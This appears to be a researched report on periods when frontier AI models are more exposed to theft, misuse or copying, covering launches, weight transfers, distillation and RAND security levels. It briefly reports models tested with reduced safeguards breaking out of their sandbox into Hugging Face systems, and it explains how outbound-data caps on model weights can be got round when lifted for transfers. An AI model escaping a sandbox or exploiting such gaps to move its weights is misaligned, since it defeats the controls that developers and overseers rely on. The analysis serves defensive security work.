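# Windows of heightened vulnerability in AI development and deployment

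## What a window of vulnerability is and when AI projects may have one

A window of vulnerability is a limited period in which a harmful event is more likely than usual or would do more damage. Strategists used the phrase for nuclear missiles, and engineers used it for software flaws. It also applies to companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, which may be easier to rob, sabotage or push into a bad decision at some moments than at others. The usual candidates are model launches, transfers of a model to another company's computers, tests with the protections off, release deadlines, changes of leadership and crises.

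A window of vulnerability can open for three reasons. The target can become more valuable, as when a company finishes a model better than anything on the market and thieves have more reason to try to steal it. Defences can drop, for instance when engineers switch off a filter to run a test. And the people in charge can run short of time, in which case they may skip a check or believe a forged message that they would otherwise have questioned. A rushed test of a new model could combine all three, but the remedies differ. Stronger security helps when the target has become more valuable, but it does little for a tired manager close to a launch, who needs a later date or a colleague with the power to say no.

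An attacker can plan to exploit a window only if they can see or predict it. Companies announce launches, so anyone can plan around them. Transfers of model files usually happen out of public view, so an outsider who does not know the date could attack during one only by luck. Insiders (employees or contractors with legitimate access who misuse it or let others use it) know far more about when these events will happen. Accidents can happen even in a window that no attacker knows about, because hurried engineers make mistakes.

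### The life of a frontier model

In training, the first stage, developers feed a very large amount of text and other data to a network of adjustable numbers, and a program changes the numbers until the network predicts the data well. The learned numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Later rounds of training include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. Much of the safety training also comes late, so a model can be capable before it behaves safely. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, warns that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured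 safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

During training, engineers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can resume after a fault or test a half-trained model. Each checkpoint is itself a model that could be stolen, and some may be more dangerous than the released model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and which Anthropic kept alongside the standard version while training one of its Claude models.

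The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff work with the model, often well before any launch. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues worry about this period because the model is more capable than anything the public has, outsiders cannot examine it, and both the model and its users often have access to code and training systems. If the gap between internal and public models widens, they expect the internal ones to attract more theft. But they think an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The start of internal use is also a juncture in itself. Anthropic's system card (a published safety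 report) for Mythos Preview includes an alignment assessment, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, from before internal deployment.

Companies typically schedule evaluation runs, which test what a model can do or tends to do, during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Tests just before launch are not enough on their own because, as METR notes, merely possessing a hazardous model is risky if thieves can get at the weights.

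Testers often remove safeguards because a model that refuses harmful requests reveals little about what someone who stole its weights could make it do. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for testing models without safety mechanisms, and OpenAI's calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Much of the protection then depends on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the model from affecting real systems. A sandbox can fail, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models "operating with reduced safeguards" broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

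At launch, a company announces a model and first opens it to outsiders, so pressure from release deadlines comes just before. In a restricted release, only approved partners get access. Anthropic has released a single model both ways. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 as the version for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These include some requests connected with unauthorized distillation, which is training one model on another's answers without the owner's permission. A rival cannot easily do this until people outside the company can query the model, so launch opens one route to copying a model even if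 its weights never leave the company.

Many customers use a model through another firm's data centres. The developer usually transfers a copy of the weights to that firm, which then has to guard them too. Only the transfer, which may take hours or days, is a window in the strict sense, since the extra copy can add to the exposure for years.

Developers also update models after release. Delaney and colleagues warn that small changes to an internal system can together make it notably riskier, even when no single change looks important, and the same seems likely for a model already on sale. A window that opens through such gradual changes has no clear start date. When a company retires a model, it stops offering it, but the weights still exist until somebody deletes them. An old model is presumably a less attractive target than a new one, though people may also watch it less closely.

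Leadership changes and crises can come at any point in this order, including the middle of a training run or the week of a launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a coarser scheme of three stages: research, with sandboxes; internal deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring; and external deployment, with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. (Monitoring means automated or human checking of what a model or user is doing, with alerts to staff.) A stage can last for months, but most of the suspected windows last days or weeks within one.

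### Where the phrase comes from

In the late 1970s some American strategists feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy US land-based missiles in their hardened underground silos. They expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have such missiles, and to last until the United States fielded new missiles later in the decade. On 2 October 1981 President Reagan announced, "A window of vulnerability is opening." A reporter asked him when the window was, since it had been suggested that it already existed and a defence official had put it at 1984 or 1987 (Reagan Library, 1981). Reagan replied that the country already faced it "in some areas", and gave NATO's front line and the balance at sea as examples, without mentioning silos.

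The window turned out not to exist. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared US estimates with Soviet archives. US intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the newer Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet military planners, using flight tests, put the distance at 350 to 400 metres. Podvig estimates that even in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the silo-destroying capability that US intelligence had reported a decade earlier. It is also unclear what the Soviet Union could have done with that capability, since the other US nuclear forces could still have retaliated. The fear nevertheless helped lead to a large and expensive US arms programme.

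*The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) describes one proposed remedy, a Pentagon plan to shuttle 200 missiles among 5,000 shelters so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters to hit. Reagan objected that the Soviet Union could build more missiles. The Pentagon ended up using existing silos and adopting a policy of being ready to launch while under attack, which could leave a president only minutes to decide on uncertain information.

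In computer security, the phrase came to describe something researchers could count. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, followed software flaws through a life cycle of birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting means automating or simplifying the attack so that people with little skill can carry it out. The security writer Bruce Schneier used a similar term that year, "window of exposure". In the passage that appears in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, this window stays open until a patch exists and users have installed it.

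Arbaugh and colleagues studied the three software flaws with the most incidents in reports from 1996 to 1999 at the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of security incidents. In all three cases, a patch had been available for at least a month before victims reported intrusions, contrary to the intuitive expectation that break-ins would climb after a flaw's discovery and fall once a patch came out. One flaw was in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and advisories with corrections followed within weeks. Break-ins rose sharply only in August, after the first attack script had appeared in June, and continued until November 1998. Another flaw was in BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses, and attackers kept exploiting it successfully for about six months.

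So most of the damage came after a patch was available, and automating the attacks did more to set it off than disclosing the flaws. The data are imperfect because victims chose whether to report, and both attackers and administrators lose interest in old flaws. Choosing the three flaws with the most incidents probably also favored long windows, so a typical flaw may have stayed dangerous for less time. Even so, the danger peaked later than one might expect.

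### Measuring a window

Both histories are reasons to compare incidents with the calendar before paying to guard a supposed window. The relative rate does this. It is the number of incidents per day inside a window divided by the number per day outside it, and it can be worked out from shares:

relative rate = (share of incidents in the window ÷ share of time in the window) ÷ (share of incidents outside ÷ share of time outside)

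A relative rate of 1 means that incidents are no more frequent in the window than in ordinary time.

A hypothetical company has ten security incidents in a year, four of them during launch periods that together make up 10% of the year. The incident rate in launch periods is 4 times the year's average (0.4 ÷ 0.1), while the rate in the rest of the year is about 0.67 times the average (0.6 ÷ 0.9). The relative rate is therefore 6, meaning that a day in a launch period has, on average, six times as many incidents as a day outside one.

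With only ten incidents, the figure depends heavily on the timing of one or two. If one of the four had happened just after the launch period ended, the relative rate would be about 3.9, and if two had, it would be 2.25. An analyst who sets the boundaries of the window after looking at the incidents can make the figure much larger or smaller. Staff may also watch more closely during a launch and catch incidents they would have missed in a quiet month, which would raise the count even if attacks had not increased.

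The relative rate also doesn't measure how much damage each incident does. A period with a relative rate of 1 is still a window if each incident in it does more damage than usual, as the theft of an unreleased model might. The ratio of expected daily losses inside the window to those outside it is the relative rate multiplied by the ratio of average damage per incident. If incidents are twice as frequent and each does three times as much damage, expected daily losses are six times as high.

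Windows of vulnerability matter for spending because safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harm) take money, computing power and time, and companies can rarely run them at full strength everywhere. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was holding back a model to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay. Strict filters also turn away honest users. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at the launch of Fable 5, so some legitimate scientific and security work could end up with the weaker model. Suppose the invented company can run a safeguard that stops half of all incidents on the days it operates. Running it only in launch periods would prevent two incidents over about 36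 days, while running it only during the rest of the year would prevent three over nearly 330 days. The safeguard would therefore prevent about six times as many incidents per day in launch periods. But running it only then would still leave the company with eight incidents out of ten, and more if attackers noticed the schedule and waited for the launch to end.

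## Case reports: model launches

Launches are the easiest of the suspected windows to study because companies publish the dates. A launch can help an attacker in three ways. It draws attention to the company, including from would-be attackers. It opens new ways of reaching the model, often through partner firms, before anyone has had much chance to find their weak points. And it gives rivals access to a better model, which they have more reason to copy. These effects can last for different lengths of time. Attention may fade within weeks, but a badly protected access route stays open until someone closes it, and a model is worth copying until a better one is released.

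### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a restricted release. Apple, Google, Microsoft, eight other named organisations and about 40 more got access for defensive security work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic withheld it from everyone else because the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers during tests, and had written working attacks.

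Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of users outside those organisations had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. They were in a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The users had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report.

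The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, says the group learned the pattern from data that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. One member also worked for an Anthropic contractor, which seems to have helped the group get in. So the group had much of what it needed before 7 April. It is unclear whether the address worked before then. If it did, the weakness was older than the launch, and the announcement gave the group a reason to try the address.

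Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* describes the environment as a contractor's development system, separate from the systems that serve paying customers. That would explain how Anthropic could secure its own computers and still lose control of who used the model.

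The access lasted at least two weeks before it became public, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had it. VKTR, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had ended their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. No findings from the investigation appear to have come out since. The only source for the claim that the group did no harm is an anonymous person who knew about the access.

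Although the timing suggests a launch-day incident, the weakness was probably a standing one, and the announcement mainly affected which model the group went for and how much people cared. Bloomberg also reported that the group had reached other unreleased Anthropic models, a point that Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) picks up from The Verge.

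David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak "was bound to happen". He told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each addition to the list made the model more likely to reach someone who should not have it. By this argument, the danger grows after launch as the list gets longer. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reported that Anthropic soon wanted to add roughly 70 organisations, which White House officials opposed on security grounds. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that by 2 June Anthropic was offering access to 150 more groups.

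A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk of a leak could grow with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each one has a 1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations. With 50 organisations it is about 39%, and with 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, and real partners differ a great deal in how careful they are. But if Lindner is right about the cause, a restricted release has the fewest routes in on launch day. The case for extra care that day would have to be that those routes are new and may still have flaws that a month of use would reveal.

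### Leaks before launches

Mythos had already been in the news for a security lapse. In late March, Fortune revealed that the model existed after finding details of it in a publicly accessible database. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reports that the lapse was in Anthropic's content management system, the software a company uses to publish pages on its website, and that Anthropic blamed "human error". Preparing a launch tends to create this kind of risk because staff load text about a secret product into a system built for publishing, where one wrong setting can make it public.

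The leaked information about Mythos did not let anyone run the model, so the harm is less direct. Outsiders can learn from such a leak that a valuable model exists and will probably launch soon, which lets attackers start planning early. It isn't known whether the Discord group used the information, but members of a channel devoted to unreleased models very likely saw the story.

A mishap at OpenAI in the same month went further because it let people use the model itself. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that the unreleased GPT-5.5 was briefly available through a menu that had gone live by mistake. Such mistakes probably do cluster before launches, because engineers are most likely to be adding the menu entry for a new model then, and on most other days there is no unreleased product to expose. They also tend to be brief, and a company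 about to sell a model to the public loses little if some customers try it early. The same mistake with a restricted model such as Mythos could defeat the purpose of restricting it.

The news agency AFP counted the Mythos access as Anthropic's third internal security issue in a month, according to Particle.news. This may indicate a cluster around the launch, but the evidence would be stronger with a count from an earlier month, such as the previous October, when fewer journalists were looking for such issues.

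### Sudden attention

The clearest example of risk from attention alone is an earlier launch. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January the company limited new sign-ups, citing "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services, but gave few details. A surge of genuine new users can also overwhelm a service, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the trouble came from attackers.

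Two days later the security firm Wiz reported that a DeepSeek database was open to anyone on the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for the company's systems. Wiz had gone looking because DeepSeek had become famous, and found the database within minutes. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. The log entries went back to 6 January, two weeks before the release of R1, so the database was in use before the launch and may well have been open then too. If so, the attention from the launch led to the discovery of an existing weakness, in this case by a firm with no hostile intent.

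Also on 29 January, someone uploaded two packages named "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. They posed as tools for using DeepSeek's models, but the security firm Positive Technologies found that they collected data from the computers of people who installed them, including passwords and keys that programmers keep in their settings. The library's administrators removed the packages quickly, but not before more than 200 downloads.

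This attack depended on the launch in a way that the open database did not, because a fake DeepSeek tool is of little use to a criminal until many programmers want a real one and don't yet know its name. DeepSeek's own security could not have stopped it, and the victims were outside the company. The January attackers also had no need to steal R1, since DeepSeek had published its weights for anyone to download. The attention around the launch was enough to attract them.

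The attention a launch draws can also lead people to test the product's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos with added protections, to the general public in June 2026. Within about a week, Amazon had warned the US government that its researchers had found a possible way around those protections, according to a news report on the website of US Representative Liccardo's office. Anthropic said the warning seemed to have triggered a government ban affecting Fable and Mythos, and disputed how serious the findings were. Any such gap presumably existed before the launch, and shorter testing would leave more of them. But a filter that only staff and a few testers have tried will face far more inventive attempts to get around it in its first public week than in all the weeks before, so a company should expect to learn of its failures during that week.

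### Copying a new model through its answers

Distillation lets someone copy a model without a break-in, by using accounts to ask it a very large number of questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
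|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for use in reinforcement learning; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

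Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. The resellers run networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's service and outside cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. A single question from such a campaign can look harmless, but Anthropic recognises the campaign when variations of that question arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill.

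The evidence about launches comes from MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic detected while it was still running. Anthropic happened to release a new model during the campaign, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made the attribution and expresses high confidence in it. Industry partners corroborated it in some cases, but Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records. Neither the post nor The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* includes a reply from any of the three companies. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter because it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts by Chinese labs, which makes the general practice easier to believe, but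 Anthropic is the only source for the 24-hour switch.

If the account is right, a copier can react to a launch within a day. That doesn't mean copying increased, since MiniMax redirected traffic it was already sending and Anthropic does not say that the total rose. If the total stayed flat, the relative rate of distillation for that launch was 1, with as many exchanges per day after the release as before. Each exchange probably became more valuable, because answers from a better model make better training material. Ordinary customers also move to a new model quickly, and without knowing how quickly, one can't say whether MiniMax switched unusually fast.

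Distillation also continues long after a launch. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of distilling Claude. One campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, and involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times as many as the three campaigns in the February report combined. Copying on this scale takes time, and a company that watched closely only around launches would miss most of it.

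Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. The methods include restricting access to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as 10 to 100 times less reasoning text. Anthropic can only count the copying it recognises, so the true reduction is smaller if some copiers have become better at hiding.

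A restriction of this kind works at any time, but it has to be in place when a model launches. If Anthropic had added it to a new model a week after release, a copier as quick as MiniMax would have had about six days to collect unrestricted answers from the best model available, and no one could have recovered them afterward.

### How far the cases support a launch window

These cases show that launches can lead to problems, but not how much more often problems occur at launches than at other times. Measuring that would also require counting the launches at which nothing happened and the incidents on ordinary days. Companies rarely announce that a launch passed without a security problem, and incidents on ordinary days become public less reliably than those at launches.

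An intrusion at Anthropic came to light in October 2026. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described how AI agents got into the company's business systems through third-party software. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the agents belonged to outside researchers at an organisation called Cathedral, who reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages and details of job offers. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Neither account links the intrusion to a launch. As with Mythos, access came through another company's product or systems, and Anthropic relies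 on such companies all year.

Journalists' focus on newly launched models is a large part of the problem with the counts. A reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the Mythos access, which led techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* to ask whether it was an isolated incident. The access made news because the launch had just made the model famous. If the same group had used an unnamed research model for two weeks in February, their source might never have called Bloomberg, and an editor might not have run the piece. Wiz's discovery of the DeepSeek database also followed from the attention a launch had brought.

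Public incident lists inherit this bias. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news coverage, so it misses incidents that received none. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), the monitor's entry on the Mythos case, has an AI-generated summary and combines the unauthorised access with a separate controversy over US agencies using Mythos despite Pentagon warnings. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents would have to decide whether to count this entry as one or two.

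The effect of uneven reporting on a relative rate is simple to state:

observed relative rate = true relative rate × (share of launch incidents that become public ÷ share of other incidents that become public)

Uneven reporting can make launches look like a window of heightened vulnerability. Suppose five developers hold 50 launches in a year, each on a separate day, and the press reports three incidents on launch days and 20 on the other 1,775 company-days. The reported incident rate is then about 5.3 times as high on launch days as on other days. But if every launch-day incident became public and only one in five of the others did, there were actually 100 incidents on other days, and the true ratio is about 1.1. These figures are invented, but a fivefold difference in reporting seems plausible because launches can get far more press attention than an incident such as a contractor misusing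 a password.

Launch incidents may also be undercounted. Intruders are harder to spot when staff are busy and new users bring a surge of unfamiliar traffic, and companies have more reason than usual to keep quiet about a problem in launch week. Some incidents must therefore stay hidden, though this probably doesn't outweigh the effect of extra scrutiny from outside.

Whether an incident counts as launch-related can also depend on which date is used. The Mythos access began on launch day and became public 14 days later. An analyst using a one-week launch window would count it as a launch incident if they sorted by the date of first access, but not if they sorted by the date of the news. A wider window would catch such delays, but it would also include more unrelated incidents. If a company launches six models a year, and each window runs from two weeks before launch to two weeks after, the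 windows cover 24 weeks, or 46% of the year, as long as they do not overlap. Nearly half of all incidents would then fall near a launch by chance alone, and could easily be blamed on it.

MiniMax's switch is the evidence least affected by these problems. Anthropic was already monitoring the campaign when it released the new model, so extra scrutiny at launch can't explain the change in traffic, and the comparison is of the same copier before and after the release. But this is a single campaign, the data come from Anthropic, which is also the accuser, and the comparison covers which model MiniMax copied but not how much it copied.

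AI companies could make the same comparison far more widely with records they already hold. They could count attempts at unauthorised access for every day of a year, apply the same detection rules throughout, include launches where nothing went wrong, and date each incident from when it began. Until some of them publish such figures, the cases are better evidence of how launches go wrong than of how often they do. The cases support having protections in place before a model is released, checking contractors' access before an announcement, and registering obvious lookalike names for software. They give little support for relaxing these measures a month after launch, when the Discord group might still have been logged in and the copiers had certainly not finished.

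## Case reports: copying and moving model weights

Before a launch, engineers copy the model's weights onto the machines that will run it, often in several data centres, some of which may belong to other companies. Many transfers therefore probably take place in the weeks before a launch. A security failure during a transfer can do more harm than one at launch. The Discord group could use Mythos Preview only while Anthropic's servers kept processing its requests, whereas someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like.

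### Where the copies are

The weights of a frontier model can take terabytes of storage. During training they are spread across the memory of a large cluster of chips, and a program saves checkpoints to storage. Engineers then copy checkpoints to other clusters, where researchers train the model further, study its inner workings or test it. Later, engineers copy the finished model to the machines that serve staff and customers. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) names five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through the developer's service, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model itself.

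Copying weights to a research cluster mainly increases the number of people with access, because researchers often need to open the weights and alter them. When a developer serves customers, the main change is in the number of copies, since a popular model has to run on many machines at once, but few people need to touch any of them. A copy for a cloud partner sits in a second company's buildings, within reach of its staff, and to send it the developer has to let terabytes out through defences meant to keep them in. Most outside testers query the model through the developer's service and never hold the weights, so testing usually adds less exposure than one might expect.

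There is some dispute over whether Anthropic adequately protects the copies of its model weights held by cloud partners. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's security standard for its more capable models, requires partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* objects that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy.) Outsiders can't easily settle this because it depends on how well each partner's controls work in practice.

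At least one copy of a model's weights has been carried by hand. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from three national laboratories share. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived there with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to a news article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado by late August, and that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier in the year. Carrying the weights kept them off the internet, so OpenAI did not have to loosen any limit on its outgoing network traffic. The armed guards protected the copy during the journey, and its safety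 has depended on the laboratory since then.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees. RAND also sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and described the security a company would need against each. These security levels, SL1 to SL5, are now the usual standard in the field.

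| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for on copies and outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights and a log of who accesses them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption whenever they move |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations; approval of each new full copy by several people, including a senior executive |
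| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on all outgoing data, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, with at most 50 gigabytes leaving per month, or in special tamper-proof devices |

The rules on copying change most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, researchers can copy weights to another server without anyone keeping count, as long as each copy meets the security rules. SL3 ends this freedom, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. A less secure extra copy is one of the 38 attack routes, because a company that guards its main store well can still have the model stolen from a neglected server. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access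 falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Companies don't publish their security levels, so the evidence comes from informed estimates. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk that May, that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps attempting parts of SL4 and some well behind. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, added that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by one of Delaney's co-authors, put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, including limits on outgoing data. Anthropic enforced these limits in its network, but RAND recommends enforcing them in hardware.

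If those estimates are right, companies made real progress in a year but still could not count on stopping a capable state that targeted them. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is only a first revision of a standard for it. METR lists weight security among the common elements of twelve companies' safety policies, but such promises are weaker evidence than outside tests, few of which are public.

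### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a frontier model helps protect its weights. An engineer can memorise a training technique but not terabytes of weights, which take time to send over a network. A company can make the transfer take longer by capping how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights.

Anthropic introduced caps on outbound data in May 2025, calling them preliminary and somewhat experimental, but gave no figures. To set them up, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made suspicious traffic easier to spot. In the longer term, it aims for a cap so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would probably be caught before getting the weights out.

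The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights overnight, in about 5.6 hours. With outgoing data capped at 1 gigabyte a day, the same copy would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. If staff noticed the theft after three days, the thief would have 0.15% of the model instead of all of it.

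A thief may not need every byte, however. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. It therefore advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the full model. For a 2-terabyte model, that would be 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 days to steal under the cap and about 33 minutes without it.

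The cap becomes a problem when the company itself has to move the model. Copying it to a new data centre would take five years under the cap, so engineers have to raise the cap or go around it. Suppose a company lifts its cap four times a year, for six hours each time. At 100 megabytes a second, about 8.6 terabytes could leave in those 24 hours, compared with 364 gigabytes over the rest of the year. About 96% of the year's capacity for outgoing data would then fall within 0.3% of the year. Lifting the cap removes most of its protection, and it does so when the staff on duty expect a large flow of outgoing data that would normally raise an alarm.

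An attacker doesn't have to know the date in advance to exploit this. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent groups, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years, so an intruder already inside can wait for the cap to rise.

Insiders are a bigger worry still, because some of them carry out the transfers. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers "basic" insiders, who don't have access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic put that risk outside the standard's scope, although these are the people most likely to carry out a transfer. Its access control should still help, since an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. Anthropic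 also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but didn't say what they were.

Engineers can make the window much smaller and still complete the transfer. They can lift the cap for only one approved destination, so that a thief would also have to control the receiving end. They can also let the authorised copy use the whole connection, so that a second copy leaving at the same time would slow it down. If the two shared the connection equally, a transfer due to take 5.6 hours would take about 11, a delay that staff should notice.

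RAND reports "heated debate" over how useful caps are. Some of its experts thought they gave excellent protection with little disruption to ordinary work, and others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. RAND's SL4 example explains some of the disagreement. For a 2-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows 100 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes a second. That is enough for roughly 800 tokens (word fragments) of plain text a second, far too little for a service with millions of users. RAND allows a company to run many separate protected systems, each with its own copy of the model, and the cap appears to apply to each system separately. This would make the cap workable, but it also multiplies the copies, and an attacker who got into several systems could combine their allowances. Caps are easier to justify on a research cluster, where staff mostly need to take out results and charts.

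### Leaks by people who had permission

There is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier company's weights during a transfer. The best-known losses of weights happened through people who already had legitimate copies.

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta had some copies taken down, but by then too many people had the weights for this to contain the leak. In January 2024 a model that seemed to come from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. RAND cites both leaks as irreversible, though it is sure in only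 one case that the leaked model was among the best of its day.

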